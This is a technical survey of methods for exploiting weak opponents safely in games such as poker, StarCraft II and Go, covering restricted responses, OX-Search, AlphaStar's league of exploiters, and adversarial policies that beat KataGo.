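Exploitation helped every starting strategy, and the flawed ones won more from the random opponent than the nearly exact ones did. This is probably because a worse starting strategy has a lower guarantee, and the budget includes everything the program earns above that guarantee. An opponent that fails to punish the program's flaws therefore adds to the budget, even if its play would be perfect against a sound strategy, and the program can take larger risks sooner.

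However, the guarantee is weaker. With the strategy from the one-size game, the program could lose almost 0.3 of a chip per hand without breaking its limit, over five times as much as with the nearly exact strategy. It lost about half the allowed amount to the switching opponent. Exploitation reduced the losses from a poor strategy there, but a better starting strategy helped far more.

Jeary and Turrini consider their method practical for heads-up no-limit hold'em, but they did not test it there. The guarantee depends on knowing the worst-case result of the starting strategy and of every strategy the program might switch to. Nobody can calculate these figures for the full no-limit game. Local best response gives only a lower bound on how much a strategy can lose, so it can't certify that a risk fits the budget. Programs such as Libratus and DeepStack also have no complete strategy to measure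 beforehand.

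## Exploiting opponents in large games by search and by learning

A program that uses restricted Nash response must recompute its strategy for the whole game whenever its opponent model changes, even if that is after every hand. This is slow even in Flop Hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that stops after the second betting round. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 190 seconds of processor time for each restricted Nash response in that game.

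A program can exploit an opponent in a large game by search or by learning. A search program computes its response during the hand, and only for the part of the game it has reached. Libratus used this kind of search to approximate an equilibrium. A learning program trains in advance against many weak opponents, so during a match it only has to recognise which kind it faces.

### Using the model to estimate the opponent's cards

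Liu and colleagues call their search method Safe Exploitation Search. The program starts from a blueprint and uses its opponent model only to estimate which cards the opponent holds when the search begins. For example, if an opponent raises with almost any hand before the shared cards appear, the estimate after a raise includes many weak hands. The program then assumes the opponent will play perfectly for the rest of the hand.

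For each hand the opponent might hold, the program compares the most they could win against a new strategy with what that hand is worth under the blueprint. Any reduction counts as an improvement. The search looks for the strategy with the highest score:

score = α × (average improvement over the estimated hands) + (1 − α) × (smallest improvement for any hand)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the program relies on the model. Suppose the opponent has either a strong or a weak hand, the model puts the chance of a strong one at 70%, and the program has three strategies to choose from. These figures are invented:

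| Strategy | Improvement against strong hand | Improvement against weak hand | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tilted | 8 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Extreme | 12 | −4 | 7.2 | −4 |

The program plays the balanced strategy if α is below about 0.54, the tilted one up to about 0.71, and the extreme one above that. The extreme strategy does worse than the blueprint if the opponent holds the strong hand less than a quarter of the time.

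Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit on exploitability:

exploitability ≤ exploitability of the best available strategy + 2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α)

Here Δ is the largest error in the blueprint's estimates of what each hand is worth, and τ is the largest proportional difference between a hand's estimated probability and its probability under equilibrium play. At α = 0 the extra term is 2Δ, the same as for ordinary safe search. The limit applies only while the denominator is positive. If an equilibrium player would hold a hand 1% of the time and the model's estimate is 3%, τ is at least 2 and the limit disappears once α reaches 0.2. The guarantee is therefore weakest against players far from equilibrium, and exploiting those players usually gains the most.

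The test opponents were much closer to equilibrium than that. Liu and colleagues created them by randomly distorting the blueprint's probabilities, and even the most distorted group was only about an eighth as far from equilibrium as a random player. The table shows results against a moderately distorted opponent when the model contained a small error. For comparison, the researchers also ran restricted Nash response as a search, so that the program relied on the model's predictions for the rest of the hand as well. The figures are meant to be compared within each column.

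| Reliance on the model (α or p) | Safe Exploitation Search: winnings | Safe Exploitation Search: exploitability | Restricted response: winnings | Restricted response: exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 29.4 | 5.2 | 29.4 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 28.1 | 1.6 | 34.8 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 42.0 | −27.2 | 134.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 55.1 | −88.9 | 981.5 |

At α = 0.3, Safe Exploitation Search won about 20% more than safe search alone and was no more exploitable. Higher values of α did not increase its winnings further. Small errors in the predicted actions were enough to make the restricted response lose to the opponent it was supposed to exploit.

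### Adaptation safety

In the example above, a program with a high α would choose a strategy that could leave it worse off than the blueprint. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) rules this out with a condition called adaptation safety, which requires the exploiting strategy to be no more exploitable than the blueprint. This is the same as ordinary safety when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. Otherwise, the program already risks some loss to a perfect opponent and can take that risk in a more profitable way.

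Suppose a program's blueprint for rock-paper-scissors is to play paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. This blueprint is exploitable for 0.25 per round, which is what it loses to an opponent who always plays scissors. If the program instead plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, it is still exploitable for 0.25 but wins 0.25 per round from this opponent.

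Ge and colleagues' method, OX-Search, rules out any strategy whose improvement is negative for some hand. From the rest, it chooses the one with the highest average improvement over the estimated hands. In the earlier example, it would choose the tilted strategy without needing a value for α. Libratus's safe solving used much the same condition, but OX-Search also uses the opponent model to choose among the strategies that satisfy it. Ge and colleagues proved that the resulting strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint, however wrong the model is.

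The proof assumes that the solver enforces the condition exactly, but in practice the solver uses a penalty of at most β, and exploitability can exceed the blueprint's by up to the game's range of payoffs divided by β. In the Flop Hold'em experiments β was 1/8, so this limit was eight times the range of payoffs and guaranteed nothing. Ge and colleagues also show how to check whether the penalty was large enough for a particular solution. In Liar's Dice, a small bluffing game, some of their strategies broke the condition.

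The measured results were better than that limit suggests. In Leduc hold'em and Flop Hold'em, OX-Search was consistently less exploitable than the blueprint, even when its estimates of the opponent's cards were badly wrong. It won about as much as Safe Exploitation Search in Leduc and more in Flop Hold'em, where winnings reached only about 25 mbb/g. Some of those winnings came from ordinary search, because the blueprint sorted hands into 200 groups for each sequence of bets and the search used 400.

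Against more heavily distorted opponents in Leduc, OX-Search won less than rival methods, which were more exploitable. Its safety condition reduces its winnings only slightly when the opponent plays well, but reduces them more as the opponent gets worse.

### Predicting the opponent's next moves

Safe Exploitation Search and OX-Search apply the opponent model only to actions the opponent has already taken. If an opponent reached the third betting round with the same hands as an equilibrium player and then folded to every bet, neither method would find anything to exploit. In a game with no hidden information, Safe Exploitation Search can't exploit any opponent.

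*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* describes two methods that also predict the opponent's next moves. In both, the program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and assumes equilibrium play after that. In the first method, continual depth-limited best response, the simulated opponent follows a model of the real one during this look-ahead. If the model is right, the program earns at least the value of the game, apart from calculation errors, but nothing limits its exploitability.

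The second method uses the modified game from restricted Nash response, in which the simulated opponent follows the model only part of the time. Apart from calculation errors, it has the same limit on exploitability as restricted Nash response.

To stay within this limit, the program must calculate how much a hostile opponent could win, including by playing differently earlier in the hand. Ordinary safe search accounts for this using a fixed alternative payoff for each hand. That is enough to check that a strategy has become no worse, but an exploiting program must calculate how much worse it has become. In one small example, a hostile opponent could win 3 points, but two standard versions of safe search estimate 3.5 and 2.

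One solution is to keep all the earlier parts of the hand in the calculation. Each step then takes longer than the one before, and the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. This is practical in poker but not in a long game such as Stratego.

In Leduc hold'em, the unrestricted method gained 74% of the maximum from a random player when it looked one action ahead and 97% when it looked five ahead. The equilibrium strategy best suited to that opponent gained 33%. In tests against poorly converged strategies, the restricted method could gain more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. Safe Exploitation Search gained only slightly more than that equilibrium strategy.

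These programs had exact models of their opponents. In Liu and colleagues' test, the model contained errors, and relying on predicted actions led to heavy losses. Predicting later moves therefore seems worthwhile only when the predictions are accurate.

The unrestricted method also played full heads-up no-limit hold'em against a recent version of Slumbot. It won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/g, compared with 1,388 ± 150 for local best response and 1,259 for the trained program of Timbers and colleagues. Slumbot's developer had supplied its complete strategy, so the program did not have to learn anything from play. The test shows that search can quickly find a profitable reply to a known strategy in a very large game. The test did not include the version with limited risk.

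### Mistakes beyond the search horizon

A program that assumes perfect play beyond its look-ahead can do worse against the opponent it is trying to exploit than it would by playing an equilibrium strategy. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 point if the choices match and nothing otherwise. If both choose tails, the second player can give the first 10 points instead of 1, which a sensible player would never do.

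Now suppose the second player chooses heads two-thirds of the time and always pays 10 when both choose tails. Always choosing tails earns the first player an average of 3.33 points, and the equilibrium strategy of choosing each side half the time earns 2. A program whose look-ahead stops before the payment values matching tails at only 1 point, so it always chooses heads, the opponent's more common choice, and earns 0.67.

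Milec and colleagues address this problem with Adapting Beyond Depth-limit. When the look-ahead ends, each player chooses from a small set of strategies for the rest of the game, as in Pluribus's search. But in the branch where the opponent follows the model, the model also determines the opponent's play after the look-ahead. The program estimates the results by repeatedly simulating the rest of the game.

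The test compared the two methods on a tiny version of Battleships, with four squares and a single one-square ship. The opponent shoots at random but always leaves the top-left corner until last, so a player who shoots first and hides the ship there always wins. The older method earned only the value of the game, 0.25, when it searched one or two opponent moves ahead, and had to search three ahead to find the winning plan. The new method found it by searching one opponent move ahead.

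In Leduc hold'em, Milec and colleagues compared the new method at p = 1, with no limit on risk, to continual depth-limited best response. These are the average winnings in chips per hand:

| Opponent | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Checks or folds in round one, bets or calls in round two | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Bets or calls in round one, checks or folds in round two | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Like the first, but folds in round two when it can't raise | 1.0 | 4.2 |
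| Like the second, with a similar change | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 randomly generated strategies | 2.475 | 2.536 |

Against the third opponent, a bet in the first round wins one chip, but checking is better because the opponent bets in the second round and then folds to a raise. The older method misses this because it assumes perfect play in the second round. The advantage against random strategies was only 2.5%, so most of the benefit comes against opponents whose worst mistakes come late.

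If the players at the end of the look-ahead could choose from every strategy worth considering, the new method would produce an exact restricted Nash response. In a Battleships game with 25 squares, they would need about 10^25 strategies. Milec and colleagues used three, and the method still found the best place for a ship in a game with more than 10^50 histories. That test covered only where to place the ship, against a scripted opponent whose strategy the program knew. In Leduc, where they used two strategies, the method could no longer find an unexploitable strategy.

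### Learning to recognise weak opponents

The search methods all need an opponent model from another source. AlphaExploitem, which extends an earlier self-play poker program called AlphaHoldem, instead learns to use the record of earlier hands directly. One neural network summarises each completed hand, including the bets and any cards shown, and a second combines these summaries into a description of the session. The program chooses an action based on this description, its cards and the betting so far.

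During training, AlphaExploitem played against its strongest earlier versions, a wider selection of its past versions, and scripted weak players, including a "maniac" that nearly always raises and a "nit" that plays only good cards. *AlphaExploitem* reports winnings in big blinds per hand, averaged over eight training runs. The researchers also hid the record of earlier hands from the trained program to measure how much that record contributed.

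| Game and opponents | With earlier hands | Without earlier hands |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Leduc hold'em, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc hold'em, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |

The program's training did not prepare it to play without this record, so hiding the record might have handicapped it unfairly. In Leduc, however, a separate program trained only against its own earlier versions also won about 0.5 from the training opponents, so the record of earlier hands seems to have roughly doubled the winnings. The new opponents were variations on similar styles, such as a milder maniac, so they are a limited test of how the program would handle unfamiliar mistakes.

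StratFormer receives more guidance than AlphaExploitem. It tracks how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five types of situation. Caen and colleagues first trained it to predict the opponent's actions, then to choose its own by imitating a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to each training opponent. The weight on equilibrium play was

λ = 0.35 × (1 − opponent's exploitability / 0.40)

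with a minimum of zero. For an opponent exploitable for 0.20 big blinds per hand, the equilibrium strategy had a weight of 17.5%. Above 0.40, the program learned only from the best response.

Over 9,000 hands against each of the twelve test opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 more big blinds per hand than equilibrium play did. Almost two-thirds of the total gain came from the most extreme maniac. Against the other eleven, the average gain was 0.041, slightly less than the 0.05 StratFormer gave up against an equilibrium player.

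It did worst against an opponent who called somewhat too often, earning 0.171 less than equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folded. A program can apparently learn to predict an opponent's actions and still choose a poor reply.

Both groups tested safety by playing their programs against an equilibrium strategy. This is a weak test, because a very exploitable strategy can still break even against equilibrium play. To find out how much these programs risk, researchers would need to train or compute opponents to exploit them, including some that deliberately play badly at first.

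### Increasing reliance on the model as evidence builds up

In July 2026, Li and Huang published a method that requires evidence before exploiting an opponent's habit and checks the exploitability of every strategy before using it. In Leduc hold'em, the program sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups of similar situations. For each action in a group, it calculates a range of plausible frequencies, using a statistical method that remains valid however often the data are checked.

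Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 10% of the time in one group of situations, and the opponent's plausible range is 38% to 62%. The program accepts a habit only if the whole range is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, so it accepts this one. It then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data, which is 28 points, and adds that to the equilibrium chance of a raise in each situation in the group.

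At six points during an 800-hand match, the program computes restricted responses to this model at different values of p. It can move up by at most two levels at a time, and it moves down if the current level has become too risky. Before using a new strategy, it calculates the strategy's exact exploitability and rejects the strategy if the result is above a chosen limit, here 0.15 chips per hand. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit but can't raise its exploitability above the limit.

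Against the 24 flawed opponents described earlier, the method gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand by the end of the matches. Data biased response gained almost as much, 0.193. A more cautious alternative, which waited for trial bets to show a profit before switching to a full best response, gained only 0.034. In a test on six of the opponents, the new method with a limit of 0.30 gained 0.234 at an exploitability of 0.254, while a constant setting of 0.7 gained 0.235 at 0.248. Since a well-chosen constant setting can earn about as much, the new method's main advantage is that it enforces the limit.

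Li and Huang also played the program against opponents designed to trap it. One of these opponents showed strong habits at first, then switched to a best response. It won 0.009 chips per hand from the program, compared with 1.25 from a version without the exploitability limit. Over 36,000 hands in three games, no expected loss exceeded the calculated exploitability by more than the solver's small margin of error. As with restricted Nash response, though, the limit applies to each hand, not to the whole match.

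Longer matches gave the program more evidence. Of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and widespread, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks, these figures were zero, one and four. Three other opponents in the larger game each made a serious mistake worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response. The program gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation in which each made its mistake came up too rarely.

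Computation time also grows quickly with the size of the game. A restricted response took 6.6 seconds in Leduc, which has 288 decision points by Li and Huang's count, and 35 seconds in the larger version, which has 780. The safety check took a few thousandths of a second, but it has to cover the entire game, which is impossible in no-limit hold'em.

### Full hold'em, people and language models

The largest test of a method with limited risk in this section was in Flop Hold'em. Only continual depth-limited best response played full no-limit hold'em, and it had no safety limit and used a complete copy of its opponent's strategy. None of these methods played against people, so data biased response, which was tested on amateurs at Poker Academy years earlier, has better evidence of success against human players.

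The artificial opponents are also a poor substitute for people. Those used by Liu and by Ge were mostly close to equilibrium, so a program could win little from them. Many of the scripted players made the same blatant mistake in every hand. A human amateur is likely to make many different errors, some only rarely, and to change style during a session.

General-purpose language models might be able to adapt without special training, because they can read a long record of earlier hands as text. *Game Arena* (2026) had such models play heads-up no-limit hold'em against one another to test how well they adapt. The organisers told the models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. As in the Polaris matches, duplicate deals reduced the effect of luck. Win rates alone can't separate adaptation from general poker skill, since a model could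 win by making fewer mistakes. A clearer test would compare the same model's results against the same weak opponents with and without the record of earlier hands.

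## AlphaStar: training against agents built to exploit it

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained against agents meant to exploit it, whereas AlphaExploitem and StratFormer trained against weak players to learn to exploit them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how these agents exposed AlphaStar's weaknesses so that it could learn to fix them. When AlphaStar played people, it kept no information about them from one game to the next.

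In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player uses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they must scout to find out what the opponent is doing. AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. Because the game is zero-sum with two players, an equilibrium strategy would be safe, but nobody can calculate one for a game this large.

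### Why self-play can go in circles

In plain self-play, an agent trains against its own latest version. If a rock-paper-scissors agent plays rock, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent makes no lasting progress because it forgets how to beat older versions.

StarCraft has many cycles in which player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million of these among the players that AlphaStar's training produced, with each player beating the next in at least 70% of games.

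Fictitious play, a method from 1951, avoids the problem by training each new strategy against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. If the first strategy is rock, the second is paper. The third is also paper, the best reply to half rock and half paper. Scissors then does as well as paper against the first three strategies. As more strategies are added, the mixture approaches one-third each of rock, paper and scissors. The mixture converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

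Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this idea as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO repeats three steps:

1. It plays the agents in a pool against one another and records the average results in a table.
2. It uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents.
3. It trains a new agent to do as well as possible against that mixture, then adds the agent to the pool.

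Fictitious play is the special case in which the mixture is always equal. Double oracle, another special case, uses an equilibrium of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with rock and add paper. With only those two throws, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so it adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply can beat that, so the method stops.

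Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game if each new agent is an exact best response. In a large game, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error from wins and losses) finds only approximate best responses, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

Lanctot and colleagues also point out that an agent trained only against equilibrium opponents gets no practice in situations those opponents never reach. A weak or eccentric player may well create such situations. The researchers therefore give every agent in the pool some chance of being chosen as an opponent.

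AlphaStar's method, league training, is closely related to PSRO. Unlike in PSRO, the main agent in a league tries to beat every player in the pool, not just an equilibrium mixture of them, according to *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023).

### The league

AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. From time to time, an agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a new "player". After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 players.

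| Type of agent | Opponents | When it adds a copy | Return to its starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Past players (50%), current main agents (35%), and past main exploiters and players it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with easier practice against their earlier versions | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
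| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of copies |

The main agents were the ones that eventually played people. Main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters were trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. It might learn a reckless early attack that fails against anyone who expects it. If the attack beats the main agent, a copy of the exploiter joins the league, and the main agent keeps facing the attack until it learns to defend against it. The exploiter is then reset to its starting network, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness than to refine the same attack. Professionals did similar work for Libratus by probing its play, which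 showed which gaps it needed to repair overnight.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

An equal mixture of past players wastes many games on players that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar instead used prioritized fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to the agent's win rate against them. The probability that agent A's next opponent is player B is

probability of B = f(A's win rate against B) / Σ f(A's win rate against C)

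where the sum covers every candidate C. The usual weighting, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours the hardest opponents, and a larger p favours them more strongly. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the same strength. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used the second weighting, because an agent learns little from losing every game.

Suppose the league has four past players:

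| A's win rate against the player | Equal mixture | Favouring hard opponents (p = 2) | Favouring close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

The first weighting also stops an agent from ignoring a rare but serious weakness. If an agent beats 99 players 90% of the time and always loses to one exploiter, fixing that weakness can raise its average win rate by only one percentage point. With p = 2, the agent meets the exploiter in about half of its games, compared with 1% under an equal mixture.

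### Human games

All twelve agents started from networks trained to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Without this start, an agent would have had little chance of discovering complex strategies by trial and error. For example, an agent that is already good with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, so it gives them up before learning to use them well.

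The human games also influenced the rest of the training. Training penalized the agents for deviating from the imitation network's choices, much as Diplodocus's training did in Diplomacy. It also sometimes rewarded main agents for following the opening and choice of units from a randomly selected human game.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect in a smaller experiment with one map and Protoss on both sides. An agent that used no human data reached an Elo rating of 149. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the rewards for human strategies raised it to 1,540. The imitation network alone scored 936, so most of the improvement from reinforcement learning depended on keeping the agents close to human play.

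### Exploiters that target AlphaStar, not its opponents

The exploiters were meant to make AlphaStar harder to exploit, not to find mistakes that people make. On the ladder (the game's online ranking system), AlphaStar used one fixed network for each race and did not know who its opponent was. It could respond to what it saw during a game, but it began the next game with the same strategy. The human data showed how people play in general, not how any particular person plays.

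Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, the scripted weak players in *AlphaExploitem* were meant to teach the program to profit from mistakes. AlphaStar's exploiters might also be poor players, but they entered the league because they could beat its agents or had run out of training time.

AlphaStar also had less to gain from exploiting weak players than a poker program does. A StarCraft win counts the same however one-sided it is. If a program already beats someone in 99% of games, a perfect model of that person can add at most one percentage point to its win rate. In poker, a program that already beats a weak opponent can still win more chips from them with a better counter-strategy.

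### Results on the ladder

The final version of AlphaStar played 30 ladder games with each race under anonymous accounts:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

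These ratings put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The imitation network had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players.

The results do not show that AlphaStar was better than the best humans. By the same calculation, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who advised the project, had a rating of 6,334, slightly above AlphaStar's best. The samples are also small. A record of 18 wins in 30 games is consistent with a true win rate of about 42% to 78%.

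### Average strength and worst-case performance

Further tests in the smaller Protoss experiment measured an agent's average strength separately from its tendency to forget. The second column of results shows forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
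| Equal mixture of past players | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, chosen by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half chosen by win rate | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced almost as high a rating as the combined method. But an agent trained by self-play alone typically lost more than half its games to at least one of its earlier versions, a weakness its rating did not reflect.

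A second test added the exploiters one type at a time and compared whole leagues by relative population performance. This is the expected result when each league plays the mixture of its agents that is hardest for the other league to beat.

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

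Both types of exploiter made the main agent stronger and the league as a whole harder to beat. However, these tests measure the worst case only among strategies that some league has already found, and a person might find another.

Vinyals and colleagues also report that the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which they take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Another possible explanation is that the exploiters became less able to find the weaknesses that remained. Later attempts to reproduce the league give some support to this second explanation.

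### Speed and camera

An earlier version of AlphaStar played test matches against two professionals in December 2018. It beat TLO, who was not playing his usual race, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by 5–0 each. DeepMind's first *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster play, noting that the program averaged 277 actions a minute to MaNa's 390.

Average action rates are misleading here, as Korzekwa (2019) shows in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. MaNa acted fastest early in the game, mostly switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar acted fastest in battle, when every action mattered. Korzekwa found that professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, measured over five seconds. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. This version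 could also see all visible parts of the map at once, while people have to move a camera.

DeepMind tightened the rules for the ladder, requiring AlphaStar to use a camera and limiting it to 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO judged the new conditions fair. In the smaller experiment, halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 points, while removing it lowered the rating by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with unlimited speed spent more effort on fine control and less on learning varied strategies. Superhuman speed is therefore a much stronger objection to the 2018 results than to the ladder results.

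### Weaknesses that people found

MaNa beat a newer version of AlphaStar in a live game in January 2019 by repeatedly exploiting its poor unit control. That version used a camera interface and had trained for only seven days, so it might have lost because of inexperience. In the earlier matches, DeepMind had chosen a different agent from the league for each game, so the professionals could not apply what they had learned about one agent to the next.

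People noticed other odd mistakes on the ladder. Korzekwa looked at recordings from players who believed they had met AlphaStar. The program sometimes trapped itself in its own base with its buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks, or stuck with a plan that was clearly failing. These games were played before DeepMind published its final results, so some may have involved a less developed version.

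The games that DeepMind released include losses to the "cannon rush", in which a Protoss player builds cannons near the opponent's base at the start of the game. Huang, Wu and colleagues say in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players beat AlphaStar easily this way, and that it rarely scouted well enough to see such attacks coming. DeepMind had tested the main agents against 17 strategies, including a cannon rush, and the agents' results against those strategies improved steadily during training. But the test opponents were also AI agents, and may have carried out the attack less skilfully than a Grandmaster would.

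Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher quoted by Garisto (2019), called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but considered it vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. The ladder games were a poor test of this because opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, and DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts to make it harder to identify. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

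### Later leagues

Exploiters need a lot of training to keep up with a main agent that is never reset. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce the league with less computing power. At the original length, one training period for the exploiters would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the problem got worse as training continued.

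Huang and colleagues at Tencent saw a similar decline in their reproduction of AlphaStar. Each new exploiter in their program, ROA-Star, concentrates on one strategy from human games instead of searching freely. Some exploiters start from the latest main agent and refine a strategy that already works well for it. Others start from the imitation network and learn a strategy that the main agent has hardly explored.

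ROA-Star also predicts which buildings and units the opponent is hiding, and receives a reward in training when scouting improves the prediction. This form of opponent modelling covers only the current game. In a test after five days of training, adding opponent modelling to the AlphaStar reproduction raised the win rate against one specialised strategy from 22% to 52%. Against three others, the win rate rose by between 6 and 10 percentage points.

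After ten days of training with the same computing power, the researchers played both main agents against all the players from both leagues:

| Program | Average win rate | Win rate against its most difficult opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar reproduction | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

The reproduction won most of its games, but one opponent beat it almost every time. The original AlphaStar trained for 44 days with far more computing power, so it may not have been as vulnerable.

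After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who were encouraged to try different ways of beating it. It drew 10–10 with two of them and beat the third 12–8. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played, so the two who drew must have won most of the later games. Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the professionals found a strategy that could beat ROA-Star consistently. That is true of these 20-game matches, but the falling win rate suggests that longer ones might have gone worse for the program.

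### Training an opponent to measure exploitability

A more direct test is to train an exploiter against a finished agent, as researchers did with DORA and the Go program KataGo. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this in *FightLadder* for the fighting game Street Fighter II, with the same character on both sides. An exploiter would win only about half its games against an equilibrium player. The table gives results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

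| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training and PSRO produced the highest ratings, but the exploiter still beat their agents in about nine games in ten. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks. These agents had no human games to learn from and trained much less than AlphaStar, so the figures can't be applied to it. But they show that an agent can have a high rating within a pool of agents and still be very easy to exploit.

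Training against exploiters can still help considerably. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tested agents that share a resource with a possible free-rider and measured how exploitable they were. An unprotected group scores 6 on this measure. Agents trained against one fixed free-rider scored 1.90 to 2.24, while those trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored 1.20 to 1.51.

Such measurements can also be misleading. *UC-PSRO* (2026) describes a simulated contest between swarms in which self-play at first seemed to make agents about ten times less exploitable. The researchers found that the reward had taught both policies in the comparison to avoid the mission and only defend themselves. The apparent advantage came from small differences in how they defended, and the researchers withdrew the claim after correcting the reward.

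## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by weaker players

KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program and plays far better than any human. A much weaker program, trained only to beat KataGo, won 97% of their games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues traced these wins to an error most amateurs would avoid.

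In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

KataGo learned through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and is superhuman above 128 visits.

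### Training an attacker against a frozen opponent

The attacker began with a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions were accurate, except that they left out KataGo's own search. In effect, the attacker was trained toward a best response to KataGo.

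Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would learn little from losing every game. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games, and later increased KataGo's search in steps up to 131,072 visits.

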